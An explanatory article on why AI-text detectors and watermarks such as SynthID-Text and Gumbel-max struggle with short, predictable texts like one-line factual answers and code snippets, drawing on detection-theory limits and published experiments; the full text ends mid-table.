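# Detecting AI authorship in short and predictable texts that cannot carry a watermark

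## Why some texts are too short or too predictable to test

AI-text detection is the task of deciding whether a person or a language model wrote a piece of text. Teachers, editors and platform moderators have wanted a reliable way to do this since chatbots came into wide use, and disclosure laws in the European Union, China and the United States now give the question legal weight. Two kinds of software try to answer it from the text alone. A watermark detector tests for a statistical pattern that the model's provider used a secret key to plant in the word choices. An unmarked-text detector judges the wording without relying on a planted pattern. Both can work on a long essay, but neither can determine whether a person or a model wrote a one-word answer such as "Paris". Much of what people read online, including one-line replies, product comments and short pieces of code, is more like that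 answer than like a long essay.

### How a model chooses its words

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything written so far. Most systems then discard the unlikely tokens. The software draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step.

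Entropy measures how uncertain that draw is. It is the sum of each token's probability times the base-2 logarithm of that probability, with the sign reversed, and is measured in bits. A choice between two equally likely tokens has an entropy of one bit, a choice among eight has three, and a choice with only one possible token has zero. The standard example of a nearly forced token is "dog" at the end of *The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog*. *Watermarking Low-entropy Generation for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that Meta's LLaMA-2-7B gave "dog" a probability above 0.8 once it had the rest of the sentence. If "dog" had a probability of exactly 0.8 and a single rival had 0.2, the entropy would be 0.72 bits. With probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, it would be 0.08 bits.

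*LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) converts entropy into a "branching factor", the effective number of plausible next tokens. It compares base models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families with versions that had alignment tuning, the later training that makes a model follow instructions like an assistant. Tuning cut the branching factor by a factor of two to five overall. At the first few positions of a response, the cut could be far larger, from 12 plausible tokens to 1.2, or from about 3.6 bits of entropy to about 0.26. The exact figures will differ for newer models. But tuning reduces the choice of tokens most at the start of a response, so it most affects short answers.

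### Shortness and predictability are separate problems

A test may fail on a text because the text has few tokens, or because few other tokens could plausibly have appeared in their place. These problems often occur together, so they are easy to confuse.

How easily a watermark can be detected depends on the total entropy of the text, so a short text can be easier to test than a long one. Suppose a user gives a chatbot a hundred countries in a fixed order and asks for their capitals. The reply runs to some 300 tokens, nearly all of them determined by the question. At an assumed 0.02 bits per token, the whole list has 6 bits of entropy. Now suppose a model writes an original joke of 30 tokens at 2 bits each, for a total of 60 bits. The joke is a tenth as long as the list and has ten times the entropy. In *Improving Detection of Watermarked Language Models*, Bahri and Wieting (2025) define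 a prompt's response entropy as this total, the average next-token entropy at each position added up over the response. They contrast the question "Where is Mount Whitney?" with a request for a dreamy haiku about a Californian trail. The haiku would be the easier of the two to detect, even though it is short.

*Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) presents a watermark that leaves no noticeable trace in the output and survives random word substitutions. It needs only one bit of entropy in a constant fraction of the tokens, much less than earlier schemes of that kind needed. The text must still be long enough, though, and a token that the model had to write cannot carry any part of the watermark.

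Detectors that judge a text by its wording have a similar problem. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) points out that people and machines complete "the quick brown fox" in much the same way, as they do a standard line of code that sums an array, so there is no difference to detect. Where there is a small difference, a longer text makes it easier to detect. In *How Short Is Too Short?*, Janga and Zhan (2026) calculated the length needed by detectors that average a score over all the tokens of a passage. The number of tokens needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between the average human score and the average machine score. In their simulated data, the gap was a quarter of a standard deviation per token, and a detector needed 298 tokens to catch 80% of machine texts while wrongly flagging 1% of human ones. By the same formula, halving the gap would raise the requirement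 to nearly 1,200 tokens. Short texts have too few tokens for the size of their gap, while the gap in predictable texts is close to zero, and no length is enough if there is no gap at all.

A text can be predictable for a model but not for people, as jokes show. In early 2023, Jentzsch and Kersting collected 1,008 jokes from ChatGPT for *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!* (2023) and found that 909 were identical to one of just 25. A choice among 25 jokes has at most 4.6 bits of entropy, however many tokens the joke contains, which is far below the 60 bits assumed above. Models still repeat themselves. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) reports on about 1.1 million poems from 16 open-weight models, which often repeated themselves on common forms and topics but came close to human variety when the prompt was rare or unusual. Genre is therefore a poor guide to the entropy of a short text.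 The prompt matters at least as much, and the tester has usually not seen it.

### What a positive result is worth

Two numbers describe how a detector performs on texts of known origin. The true-positive rate is the share of AI-written texts that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of human texts that it flags. To work out how likely it is that AI wrote a flagged text, a moderator or teacher also needs the base rate, which is the share of AI-written texts among all the texts being tested.

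In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) gives the example of a detector with a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5%. If AI wrote 1% of 10,000 essays, the detector would flag 95 of the 100 AI essays and 495 of the 9,900 human ones, so only 16% of the 590 flagged essays would be AI-written. If AI wrote half of the essays, about 95% of the flagged essays would be AI-written.

Bayes' rule gives the same answers in one line. Divide the true-positive rate by the false-positive rate to get the likelihood ratio of a flag, here 95/5 = 19: a flag is nineteen times more probable if an AI wrote the essay than if a person did. Then multiply the odds before the test by that ratio. At a base rate of 1% the odds start at 1 to 99 and end at 19 to 99, which is 16%. At a base rate of one half they go from even to 19 to 1. A weaker detector that flags 10% of AI texts and 5% of human ones has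 a likelihood ratio of 2, and moves a 1% suspicion to 2%. (Schnell also warns that a figure such as "98% AI-generated" on a detector's screen need not be a probability of this kind at all. It may be a raw score, or an estimate of how many sentences look machine-made.)

A likelihood ratio can be calculated for a particular wording as well as for a flag. Short texts usually reveal little about their authorship, but the ChatGPT jokes are an exception. The most frequent, about a scarecrow who was outstanding in his field, made up 14% of the sample. If, for illustration, one human joke in 500 were that one, seeing it would carry a likelihood ratio of about 70, enough to raise a 1% suspicion to 41%. The same sentence could carry almost no watermark signal. The real likelihood ratio is unknown, because all 25 jokes were already on the web and nobody has a reliable count of how often people copy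 them.

### The limit on any test that reads only the text

The texts themselves limit how accurate a detector can be, however well it is engineered. Statisticians express this limit using the total variation distance between two sources, here an AI and a person. For any set of possible texts, the AI's text has some probability of falling in the set, and so does the person's. The total variation distance is the largest difference between these two probabilities across all such sets. It is 0 when the two sources are equally likely to write any given text, and 1 when no text could come from both.

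The limit follows almost at once. A detector amounts to a set of texts, the ones it flags. Its true-positive rate is the probability that an AI's text lands in that set, its false-positive rate is the probability that a person's text does, and the difference between them cannot exceed the largest difference that any set allows. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, state it as an inequality, in which TV stands for the total variation distance:

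true-positive rate ≤ false-positive rate + TV

Suppose that, when asked for the capital of France in one word, an AI writes "Paris" 99.9% of the time and people write it 98% of the time, with slips and wrong guesses making up the rest. The distance between the two distributions is 0.019, so a detector that may wrongly flag 1% of human answers can catch at most 2.9% of AI answers. "Paris" is the only answer the AI gives more often than people do, so the best available policy is to flag about one "Paris" in a hundred at random, which catches only 1.02% of AI answers. The likelihood ratio of "Paris" is 1.02, so seeing that answer should raise an even chance of AI authorship to only 50.5%.

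Nobody can list and count all the possible texts in ordinary prose, so the distance between human and AI text is unknown. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, notes that a detector's success sets a lower bound on it: 90% accuracy on an even mix of human and AI texts would mean a distance of at least 0.8. A detector's failure proves much less, since a better detector might still succeed. Experiments with particular detectors therefore can't support sweeping claims that AI text is undetectable, because those claims need an upper bound on the distance.

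Garland's main objection is that the usual picture assumes a single human source. Each student writes differently, and the person judging an essay seldom knows how that student writes. If a university wants to promise every student a false-positive rate of at most 1%, detection is limited by the distance between the AI's writing and that of the most similar student. If that distance is 0.05, the detector can catch at most 6% of AI submissions. Constrained tasks make detection harder because they make students' answers more like one another's and more like the AI's. Garland's example is a 500-word summary, and a one-line factual answer is much more constrained.

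### Writing the words and changing them

The error rates and the limit both assume that each text was written by either a person or an AI, but many texts are a mix of the two. A person may draft a comment and ask a chatbot to fix the grammar, dictate an argument and let the model write it up, or write in Turkish and post a machine translation in English. In the translated comment, the model chose every word, but all the content came from the person. Whether an AI wrote it depends on whether the person asking wants to know about the wording or the content.

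A two-way detector must label each of these "human" or "AI", and its labels reflect the rule its makers used to sort their training texts. Janga and Zhan count text as human only if people wrote it without any help from a model, and as machine text only if a model produced it from a prompt. Their guarantee on false positives does not cover mixtures. Bahri and Wieting count a human text as AI when a model reproduces it word for word from its training data, so under their rule the scarecrow joke is AI text when ChatGPT tells it.

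Some researchers treat AI-edited text as a separate class. *MixDetect* (Bao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) goes further by estimating, for each word, whether an AI changed it and how drastically. The overall score is the share of words changed multiplied by the average size of the change. Light retouching of 80% of the words at an intensity of 0.2 gets the same score, 0.16, as heavy rewriting of 20% of them at 0.8, so the paper reports the two components separately. Scores rose when an AI edited a text further and fell when people edited AI text. In a twelve-word comment, however, an AI may change only two words, and a share estimated from so few words is of little use.

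Editing a text with AI can also make detectors more likely to classify it as human-written. Schnell recounts a 2023 experiment by Weixin Liang and colleagues on 91 English essays by non-native speakers, in which asking ChatGPT to enrich the vocabulary lowered the average false-positive rate of seven detectors from 61.3% to 11.6%.

The term "AI-written" is best kept for text whose words a model generated from a prompt. Saying that a model edited or translated a text is a different claim, and each needs its own evidence.

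### Where evidence can come from

The limit depends on what a test observes, so getting past it requires more evidence. Evidence about who wrote a text can come from its wording, a collection of texts from the same source, records that the provider or the writer kept, and the author's own declaration.

Wording is the easiest evidence to examine, and everything said so far about length, entropy and distance applies to it. A watermark is also part of the wording. It shifts the AI's word choices away from what they would otherwise have been, which increases the distance wherever the model had a choice.

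A collection of texts can sometimes be classified even when each text is too short or predictable to classify alone. Chakraborty and colleagues give the example of a Twitter account that may be a bot. If its posts are independent and all come from one source, the distance between a human collection and a machine one approaches 1 as posts accumulate, provided the distance for a single post is not zero. The number of posts needed grows with the inverse square of that single-post distance, so it would take thousands of texts as uninformative as "Paris". The result also applies only to the account as a whole, and a person may still have typed any given post.

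Records may show where a text came from even when its wording is predictable. A provider that logs its model's outputs, storing them for later look-up, may be able to show that the model produced a certain sentence at a certain minute for a certain user. A writer may have drafts, notes and a document's version history. Schnell recommends preserving such material during the work rather than trying to reconstruct the history afterwards, and adds that even a cryptographically signed record can be incomplete or untrue, because the signature shows only who vouched for the history and that nobody has altered it since.

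The author's declaration is the only one of the four that can easily describe how a person and AI tools both contributed to a text. The declaration in Schnell's paper names the OpenAI models that helped with the structure, early drafts and language editing, the Anthropic model that reviewed the manuscript, and the parts that Schnell rewrote. No detector could have recovered that account from the finished prose. But a declaration is only as reliable as the person making it is honest, and someone who has pasted in a chatbot's one-line answer against the rules has good reason not to disclose it.

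## A factual answer from a watermarked model

Someone asks Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for the title of Isaac Newton's most famous work and pastes the reply into a forum thread. A moderator later wants to know whether Claude wrote it. Since August 2026, Anthropic has added a watermark to the text its models generate, and it has a detector for it. A short factual answer is nearly the worst case for that detector because of how the watermark is added.

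Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reported the launch of Claude's text watermark on 12 August. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explained the method two days later. The watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind developed and uses in its Gemini models. Both belong to a family of watermarks that began with a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Anthropic adopted the watermark to comply with the EU AI Act but applies it worldwide because it has no durable way yet to limit it to one region.

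### How the key replaces the random draw

A watermarked model computes the same token probabilities as an ordinary one, but it picks each token using a secret key and the last few words instead of a random number. Anthropic compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The moves look just as random to the players, but anyone who knows pi can check a record of the game against its digits.

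*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes how SynthID-Text chooses each new token. The software combines the key with the four most recent tokens to compute a seed, a number that looks random but is always the same for the same inputs. It uses the seed to give every token in the vocabulary a list of scores, each of them 0 or 1. The software then draws candidates from the model's probabilities, often drawing the same token several times, and runs a knockout tournament. Candidates are paired at random, and the one with the higher first score advances. Ties are broken at random. The winners are then compared on their second scores, and so on until one token is left, which goes into the text. A three-round tournament starts with eight candidates, but the experiments mostly used thirty rounds.

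Sebastian Raschka (2026), a machine-learning researcher and author, illustrates the method with "The weather today is cold and", which the model might continue with "grey" (probability 0.50), "overcast" (0.30), "gloomy" (0.15) or "cloudy" (0.05). Suppose the seed gives "overcast" and "cloudy" a score of 1 and the other two a score of 0. In a single match, the software draws two candidates and keeps the higher scorer, so the probability of "overcast" rises from 30% to 49.5% and that of "grey" falls from 50% to 32.5%. With the opposite scores, "grey" would rise to 67.5% and "overcast" would fall to 10.5%. The two cases average to the original 50% for "grey" and 30% for "overcast".

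Over many seeds, then, the model uses each word as often as it would have without the watermark. Dathathri and colleagues call such a scheme non-distortionary. They compared ratings of nearly 20 million live Gemini responses, some watermarked and some not, and found no loss of quality. A tournament with more than two candidates in each match leaves a stronger watermark, but it changes the model's word frequencies and somewhat reduces quality.

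When a model continues the sentence "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", every candidate the software draws may be "Mathematica". Each match then compares that word with itself, so it wins whatever its scores are, and the key has no influence on the choice.

### How a detector scores the result

The detector needs the key and the text, but not the model or the prompt. At each position, it recomputes the seed from the key and the preceding tokens, then looks up the scores the seed gives the token there. It then averages all the scores in the text. A person who doesn't know the key picks tokens without regard to their scores, so if scores of 0 and 1 are equally likely, human text averages about 0.5. Watermarked text should average higher, and the detector flags a text whose average exceeds a set threshold.

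How much more depends on how often the two candidates in a match differ. The winner has a score of 1 three times out of four when the candidates are different tokens, but only half the time when they are the same token. With the weather probabilities, two draws differ 63.5% of the time, and the expected first-round score is 0.66. If the model gives "Mathematica" a probability of 0.99, two draws differ only 2% of the time and the expected score is 0.505. Random variation easily hides such a small excess. With first-round scores alone, the average marked text would need about 54 choices like the one about the weather to reach the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate, or more than 50,000 choices like "Mathematica". The later rounds add evidence, but each uses up some of the available entropy, so they add less and less.

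A watermark is also harder to detect in very short replies if the seed depends on the four preceding tokens, as it does in SynthID-Text. For the first four tokens of a reply, some or all of those preceding tokens are in the prompt, so a detector that sees only the reply can't rebuild the seeds. The reply "Principia Mathematica" may be hardly longer than four tokens.

### What Anthropic says about short and factual text

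Anthropic is open about these limits. It says that detection doesn't work well on small samples, where there are fewer word choices, and that the mark is sparser in factual passages. The Newton sentence is its own example: only "Mathematica" is right, so the watermark has nothing to act on. It says the same of the token after "2 + 2 =". Code often has to be exact, so it generally carries less of the watermark than prose does, though the comments in it and any arbitrary names can carry some. (Other researchers have designed watermarks specifically for code.)

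Proofreading causes a similar problem. When Claude corrects only the grammar and punctuation of someone's text, it copies nearly every word, so only the few corrections can carry the watermark. A translation is different because Claude chooses every word. Axios stressed the opposite risk, that a communications team could add an AI watermark to its own press release just by asking Claude to clean it up. If Claude reworks a long release throughout, the changes may add up to a detectable watermark, but two corrected commas in a short comment almost certainly won't.

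A detected mark means that Claude was probably involved at some point, but it doesn't show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it. A missing mark is even less informative, because the text may come from a person, from another company's model with a different key, or from Claude in a passage with too few word choices for a watermark. Anthropic's help page *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists a very short passage among the reasons Claude's text may carry no detectable mark.

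The moderator may not be able to run the test, because the detector was still in private preview as of early December 2026. Anthropic offered it to eligible organisations such as regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups, and to selected businesses that need to check their own Claude output. A school could apply as an educational organisation, but online forums are not among the examples. Anthropic plans to widen access.

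The help page lists 19 models that support the text watermark, from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2. For six older models, the mark may be unreliable if a developer changes sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how strongly the model favours its most probable tokens.

### The most that such a watermark can catch

Any watermark that leaves the model's output probabilities unchanged faces a mathematical limit on short answers that better engineering cannot remove. The proof takes only a few lines.

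Let p(x) be the probability that the model gives the reply x to a certain prompt. Suppose the detector promises that, over random keys, it will flag any fixed text with probability at most a. This protects people whatever they write, because they choose their words without knowing the key. To catch the model's reply x, two things have to happen together: the model has to write x, and the key has to be one for which the detector flags x. The first has probability p(x) and the second has probability at most a. The probability of both can't be greater than the smaller of the two. Adding this up over all possible replies gives

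true-positive rate ≤ the sum over all x of min(p(x), a)

Suppose Claude could answer the Newton question in three ways, with probabilities 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, and the detector is allowed to wrongly flag 1% of texts. Each possible answer can add at most 1 percentage point to the share of Claude's answers that the detector catches, so it can catch at most 3% of them. With eight equally likely answers, the limit is 8%. The detector can catch every answer only if none has a probability above 1%, which requires at least a hundred possible answers.

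Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Optimal Statistical Watermarking*, state the result as a miss rate. The lowest possible miss rate is the sum of p(x) − a over all replies x more probable than a, and subtracting it from 1 gives the limit above. They also describe an ideal watermark that reaches this limit. In effect, its key predicts the model's entire reply, and the detector flags only that reply. It flags the most probable replies only some of the time, to keep false positives within the promised rate. To do this, the detector has to know the model and the prompt. If the model can give only one reply, the true-positive rate equals the false-positive rate, so the moderator learns nothing from a flag.

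*Theoretically Grounded Framework for LLM Watermarking* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2024) later derived the same minimum miss rate for every combination of watermark and detector in a framework that covers most existing schemes. *Fundamental Limits of Statistical Watermarking for LLMs* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proved that a better choice of the random sequence that the watermark and detector share can't lower this rate, though a good choice makes the detector simpler.

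The limit also caps how strong a flag can be as evidence. Each possible reply adds at most the false-positive rate, a, to the true-positive rate, so the likelihood ratio of a flag can't exceed the number of possible replies. With three phrasings, a flag could raise a moderator's suspicion from 1% to at most about 3%, or from 50% to at most 75%. A stricter threshold doesn't raise the cap, because at a false-positive rate of 0.1% the detector would catch at most 0.3% of the answers.

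Entropy is a good guide to the limit but does not determine it exactly. A model that chooses evenly among 64 replies has 6 bits of entropy and a limit of 64% at a 1% false-positive rate. A model that gives one reply half the time and otherwise picks evenly from a thousand others also has almost exactly 6 bits, but its limit is 51%, because the most common reply nearly always goes undetected. Factual questions tend to produce this pattern, with one reply much more likely than any other.

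A secret key still gives a detector an advantage. If people and a model chose in the same way among a hundred equally likely answers, the total variation distance between their answer distributions would be zero, and a detector without the key could do no better than chance. With the key and an ideal watermark, a detector could identify all the model's answers. The key doesn't help when a question has only one possible answer.

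A provider could raise the limit by letting the watermark change what the model says. Under Huang and colleagues' formula, a watermark that may shift 5% of the probability to other replies lets the detector catch up to 5 percentage points more, or 8% of the Newton answers instead of 3%. But about one reply in twenty would then be one the model would not normally give. In a two-word factual answer, that means odd phrasing or a wrong title.

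### How much length helps

The limit applies to an ideal watermark. Among practical schemes, the effect of length is easiest to calculate for Gumbel-max, which Aaronson proposed. Gumbel-max is related to SynthID-Text but is not the method Claude uses. For each candidate token, the software computes a pseudo-random number R between 0 and 1 from the key and the preceding tokens. It then writes the token with the highest R^(1/p), where p is the token's probability. This favours tokens with a high R but still picks each token with its original probability overall. The detector recomputes R for every token in a text and adds up the values of −ln(1 − R).

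Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, a paper from Meta that builds on Gumbel-max, give the formulas. In a text of T tokens without the watermark, the score has a mean of T and a variance of T. In a watermarked text, the expected score is at least

T + 0.645 H

where H is the entropy of the text in nats (one nat is 1.44 bits) and 0.645 is π²/6 − 1. The paper's notation needs some care. It defines H as the sum of −p ln p over the positions in the text, and in the proof p is the probability of the chosen token only, so the sum leaves out the other candidates. The inequality also holds for the full next-token entropy, added up over the text. A chosen token of probability p adds at least 1 + 0.645 ln(1/p) to the expected score, and the average of ln(1/p) over the model's choices is the entropy.

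A 30-token reply with 0.3 nats of entropy per token has 9 nats in total. The bound guarantees an average score only 5.8 points above the 30 expected without a watermark, and the standard deviation of an unmarked score is 5.5. Keeping false positives at 1% requires a threshold of about 44, well above the guaranteed average of 35.8. A 200-token reply with the same entropy per token has 60 nats. Its guaranteed average is 238.7 and the threshold is about 234, so the detector has roughly an even chance of catching it. The real chances may be somewhat better in both cases, since the bound is only a minimum. The gap between the guaranteed and unmarked averages, measured in standard deviations, grows with the square root of the length, from 1.1 at 30 tokens to 2.7 at 200.

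By the same formula, a text's entropy can matter far more than its length. The 300-token list of capitals described earlier has 6 bits of entropy, so the watermark would guarantee an excess of just 2.7 points, against a standard deviation of 17. The 30-token joke, with 60 bits, would average at least 56.8 points, well above its threshold of 44.

Experiments with real text show the same pattern. Huang and colleagues ran Meta's Llama-2-7B-chat at different temperatures and compared how many tokens several watermarks needed before a detector could find them at a false-positive rate below 2%. At a temperature of 0, the model always writes its most probable token, so the text has no entropy.

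| Watermark | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max | impossible | 890 | 190 | 93 |
| Green list | 65 | 63 | 77 | 136 |
| Huang and colleagues' ideal scheme | impossible | 60.5 | 24 | 15 |

The green-list watermark from *A Watermark for Large Language Models* uses the key to mark part of the vocabulary as "green" and makes those tokens more probable. Because this changes the model's output, it works even at a temperature of 0. The ideal scheme needs only 15 tokens at a temperature of 1, but detection requires knowing the model and the prompt, and a moderator looking at a pasted reply usually knows neither. All these figures may be optimistic for current models, because Dathathri and colleagues note that larger and more advanced models tend to make more certain next-token predictions.

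Dathathri and colleagues name length and entropy as the two main influences on SynthID-Text's detection rate too. SynthID-Text performs about as well as Gumbel-max on long text. When Sander and colleagues watermarked long mathematical reasoning with both schemes, the average strength of the evidence was almost the same, about 14 to 15 on a scale where each point means chance alone is ten times less likely to produce the result. Gumbel-max's results on shorter text are therefore a reasonable guide to SynthID-Text's performance, though not a measurement of it.

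Sander and colleagues also tested their improved version on answers to 6,000 questions in five languages, written by OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B. The answers averaged 150 tokens. The detector caught 63.3% of them at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 633. It missed more than a third of the answers, even though they were many times longer than a book title.

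TextSeal gets part of its advantage by giving more weight to tokens where the model had a real choice. The detector estimates the entropy at each position with a small language model and gives low-entropy tokens less weight, so they add less noise to the score. In one test, this weighting made the typical text's score about 25 times less likely to arise by chance. A weighted test could pick out the few free choices in a mostly factual paragraph, but the answer "Principia Mathematica" may contain none.

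### One bit of entropy per token

The watermark by Mazor and colleagues might suit predictable text better than earlier schemes because it needs only one bit of entropy in a constant fraction of the tokens. Earlier schemes with comparable protection against editing needed an amount of entropy that grows with vocabulary size, unless they made strong assumptions about the model's output.

The watermark hides a codeword, a string of bits that looks random to anyone without the key. At each position, the software steers the model's choice towards a token that matches the next bit of the codeword, as far as it can without changing the probabilities. Where only one token is possible, it matches the bit only by chance, and any mismatch counts as an error. The codeword comes from an error-correcting code, so the detector can recognise it despite many errors. Under a standard cryptographic assumption,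 the watermark survives even if someone later replaces almost half of the tokens at random.

The main advance is robustness to edits. An earlier watermark by Christ, Gunn and Zamir already worked with less than one bit per token, but only if a large block of the text stayed unchanged.

The text still has to be long because error correction depends on repetition. A single uncertain token provides only weak evidence about the codeword, so the detector has to combine evidence from many tokens before it can tell a damaged codeword from a random string. The theorem does not give a minimum number of tokens that a moderator could use.

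The min(p, a) limit implies a minimum length for detecting every watermarked answer. Suppose that one token in ten is a fair choice between two options and the rest are forced. A 30-token answer then has three free choices and eight possible wordings. At a 1% false-positive rate, no watermark that preserves the model's probabilities can detect more than 8% of such answers. Seven free choices give 128 possible wordings, enough for the limit to reach 100%, but at one free choice per ten tokens, that takes 70 tokens. A practical watermark would need many more tokens, particularly if it had to survive editing.

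### Adding a detector that reads the wording

The min(p, a) limit assumes a guarantee that covers every possible text, including texts that no person would write. A detector that models how people write can exceed this limit by flagging wordings that are common from a model and rare from people. Bahri and Wieting of Google DeepMind tested this by combining watermark scores with scores from detectors designed for unwatermarked text.

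In the main experiment, Google's Gemma-7B-instruct answered prompts that asked it to brainstorm, write, summarise or answer general questions. The detectors had to tell the first 100 tokens of its answers from human answers to the same prompts, with equal numbers of each. The Gumbel-max watermark alone classified 90.4% of the texts correctly. A classifier based on the language model RoBERTa, trained to recognise Gemma's writing, classified 86.0% correctly. A simple statistical model that used both scores was 98.3% accurate. Binoculars, a detector that needs no training on Gemma's output, was more accurate than the RoBERTa classifier on its own, at 93.1%, but combining it with the watermark gave only 96.8%. The RoBERTa classifier added more because it stayed accurate on low-entropy answers, where the watermark was weakest. On the fifth of prompts with the least entropy, adding the RoBERTa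 classifier raised accuracy from 75% to over 95%.

That is a large gain, but even the most predictable answers in this experiment were much longer than a book title. Bahri and Wieting prevented the model from stopping before 250 tokens and used only prompts whose human answers had at least 50. If someone had asked for Newton's most famous work, Gemma would have had to go on for several more paragraphs, giving both detectors text that a real short answer doesn't contain. Bahri and Wieting also tested excerpts as short as 25 tokens, and the combinations generally still did better than either detector alone, but these excerpts were the openings of long answers rather than complete short ones.

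A moderator also needs to convert the accuracy figures into likelihood ratios to use them. A detector that was 95% accurate on both human and AI text would have a likelihood ratio of 19 for its flags, no better than the one in Schnell's example. Paraphrasing also weakens the combination. After Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro reworded the answers, the watermark detector did little better than chance, and most combinations relied almost entirely on the other detector.

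A hybrid also gives up the watermark's most useful guarantee, a false-positive rate that holds for any human writer because it follows from the randomness of the key. A trained classifier's error rate depends on whose writing it learned from and whose it is judging. Sander and colleagues avoided SynthID-Text's trained detector for this reason. They argue that such a detector can't guarantee, for example, at most one false accusation in 10,000 documents, and they found that it became much less accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text.

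## A code snippet

A contributor sends this Python function to an open-source project, and the maintainer who reviews it wants to know whether an AI wrote it.

```python
def is_prime(n):
    # Return True if n is a prime number
    if n < 2:
        return False
    if n % 2 == 0:
        return n == 2
    for i in range(3, int(n ** 0.5) + 1, 2):
        if n % i == 0:
            return False
    return True
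```

The ten lines come to roughly 80 tokens, most of which follow from what came before. Python's syntax fixes the colons, brackets and indentation, and correctness fixes most of the numbers and return values. The writer could choose the function's name, the parameter `n`, the loop variable `i` and the whole comment, and could swap the two opening tests without affecting any result. But the writer chooses each name only once. After `n` appears in the first line, its five later uses in the code have to match.

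In *Invisible Entropy*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) give an extreme example of predictable code. After `import numpy as`, the next token is almost certainly `np`, and the entropy is 0.048. In *HeavyWater and SimplexWater*, Tsur, Long and colleagues (2025) found that when Meta's Llama-2-7B completed code, one token had at least half the probability in 93% of steps. The share was 90% when it answered questions about finance, but a writer of prose can usually swap a word without breaking anything.

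The min(p, a) limit from the Newton example shows how little room this may leave. Suppose a model picks evenly among four function names, three parameter names, two loop variables and the two orders of the opening tests, and writes no comment. That gives 48 versions, so a watermark that preserves the model's probabilities can catch at most 48% of the model's snippets at a 1% false-positive rate. If the task already specifies the function's name and parameter, as programming exercises often do, only four versions remain and the limit is 4%. A comment could add more choice than all the names together, but a contributor can easily delete it.

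### Counting the tokens that could have differed

Most of the watermarks that researchers have tried on code get around this limit by changing what the model writes. They build on the green-list watermark, which favours a secret set of "green" tokens. If half the vocabulary is green, the detector counts the green tokens G in a text of T tokens and computes

z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4)

A z-score above 2.33 corresponds to a false-positive rate of about 1%. Suppose the function has 80 tokens and the watermark makes all ten freely chosen tokens green. About 35 of the 70 forced tokens are also green by chance. The total of 45 green tokens gives a z-score of only 1.1, because most of the tokens are forced and the watermark can't affect them.

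In 2024, Taehyun Lee and colleagues proposed a remedy called SWEET. It marks only the tokens whose entropy is above a threshold, and its detector counts only those. In the example, ten green tokens out of ten give a z-score of 3.2, which would occur by chance in about one in a thousand snippets. If there were only five such tokens, all five would be green by chance once in 32 snippets, which is too often for a 1% threshold. Another method from 2024, EWD, marks every token but gives the high-entropy ones more weight at detection, much as Meta's TextSeal does.

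Both detectors must run a language model over the snippet to find where the entropy was high. Gu and colleagues used StarCoder, a programming model with 15.5 billion parameters. When they used a one-billion-parameter model instead, SWEET's detection rate on one test fell from 79% to 62%. Their method, Invisible Entropy, replaces the large model with a network of 130 million parameters that predicts only whether the next token's entropy is above or below the threshold. It detected 79% of the snippets, the same rate as SWEET with StarCoder.

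However, entropy is an imperfect guide to which tokens carry evidence. Huang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Low-Entropy Watermark Detection via Bayes’ Rule Derived Detector*, illustrate this with a prime-number function like the one above. Programmers nearly always write the test for even numbers as `n % 2 == 0`, although `n % 2 < 1` also works. If a watermark pushes the model to write `n % 2 < 1`, that choice is strong evidence of the watermark, but SWEET and EWD largely ignore it because the entropy at that position is low.

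Their detector asks of each token how much more probable it is with the watermark than without. The answer depends on g, the total probability that the unmarked model gives to green tokens at that position. If the watermark multiplies the weight of every green token by 7.4, the strength used in most of their tests, the likelihood ratio is

7.4 / (1 + 6.4g) for a green token, and 1 / (1 + 6.4g) for a red one.

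A green token that had a 2% chance of appearing has a likelihood ratio of 6.6, while one that had a 98% chance has a ratio of 1.02. If `i` and `j` were equally likely and one is green and the other red, the ratio is 1.8 when the green letter appears and 0.24 when the red one does. The detector multiplies the ratios for the whole snippet. Huang, Su and colleagues prove that no other detector can detect more marked text at the same false-positive rate, but the proof counts false positives among the same model's unmarked output. Human code has different token probabilities, which nobody knows exactly.

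Tsur and colleagues redesigned the watermark instead, and kept the model's average probabilities unchanged. Their software gives each token a score that depends on the key and favours high-scoring tokens as far as the averages allow. SimplexWater uses scores of 0 and 1, arranged so that any two tokens differ in score as often as possible. When one token has at least half the probability, no other scheme with two scores can guarantee a larger rise in the average score. The guaranteed rise is still small, at about 0.05 when the top token has a probability of 0.9. HeavyWater draws its scores from a distribution that includes a few very large values, so a single free choice can sometimes leave strong evidence.

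HeavyWater left stronger evidence than Gumbel-max and SynthID-Text in code-completion tests. But the outputs were 300 tokens long. Tsur and colleagues also judged quality mainly by how probable the marked text was under the original model, which doesn't show whether the code worked.

### Results on short programming problems

Two sets of Python problems provide a better check because they include tests of whether a solution runs correctly. HumanEval has 164 problems, each giving the model a function's first line and a description of what the function should do. MBPP has 974 tasks for entry-level programmers. Huang, Su and colleagues used StarCoder2-7B with a green-list watermark to solve problems from both sets, then ran several detectors on every solution longer than 15 tokens. The table gives the percentage of watermarked solutions that each detector identified.

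| Detector | HumanEval, 1% false positives | HumanEval, 5% | MBPP, 1% | MBPP, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
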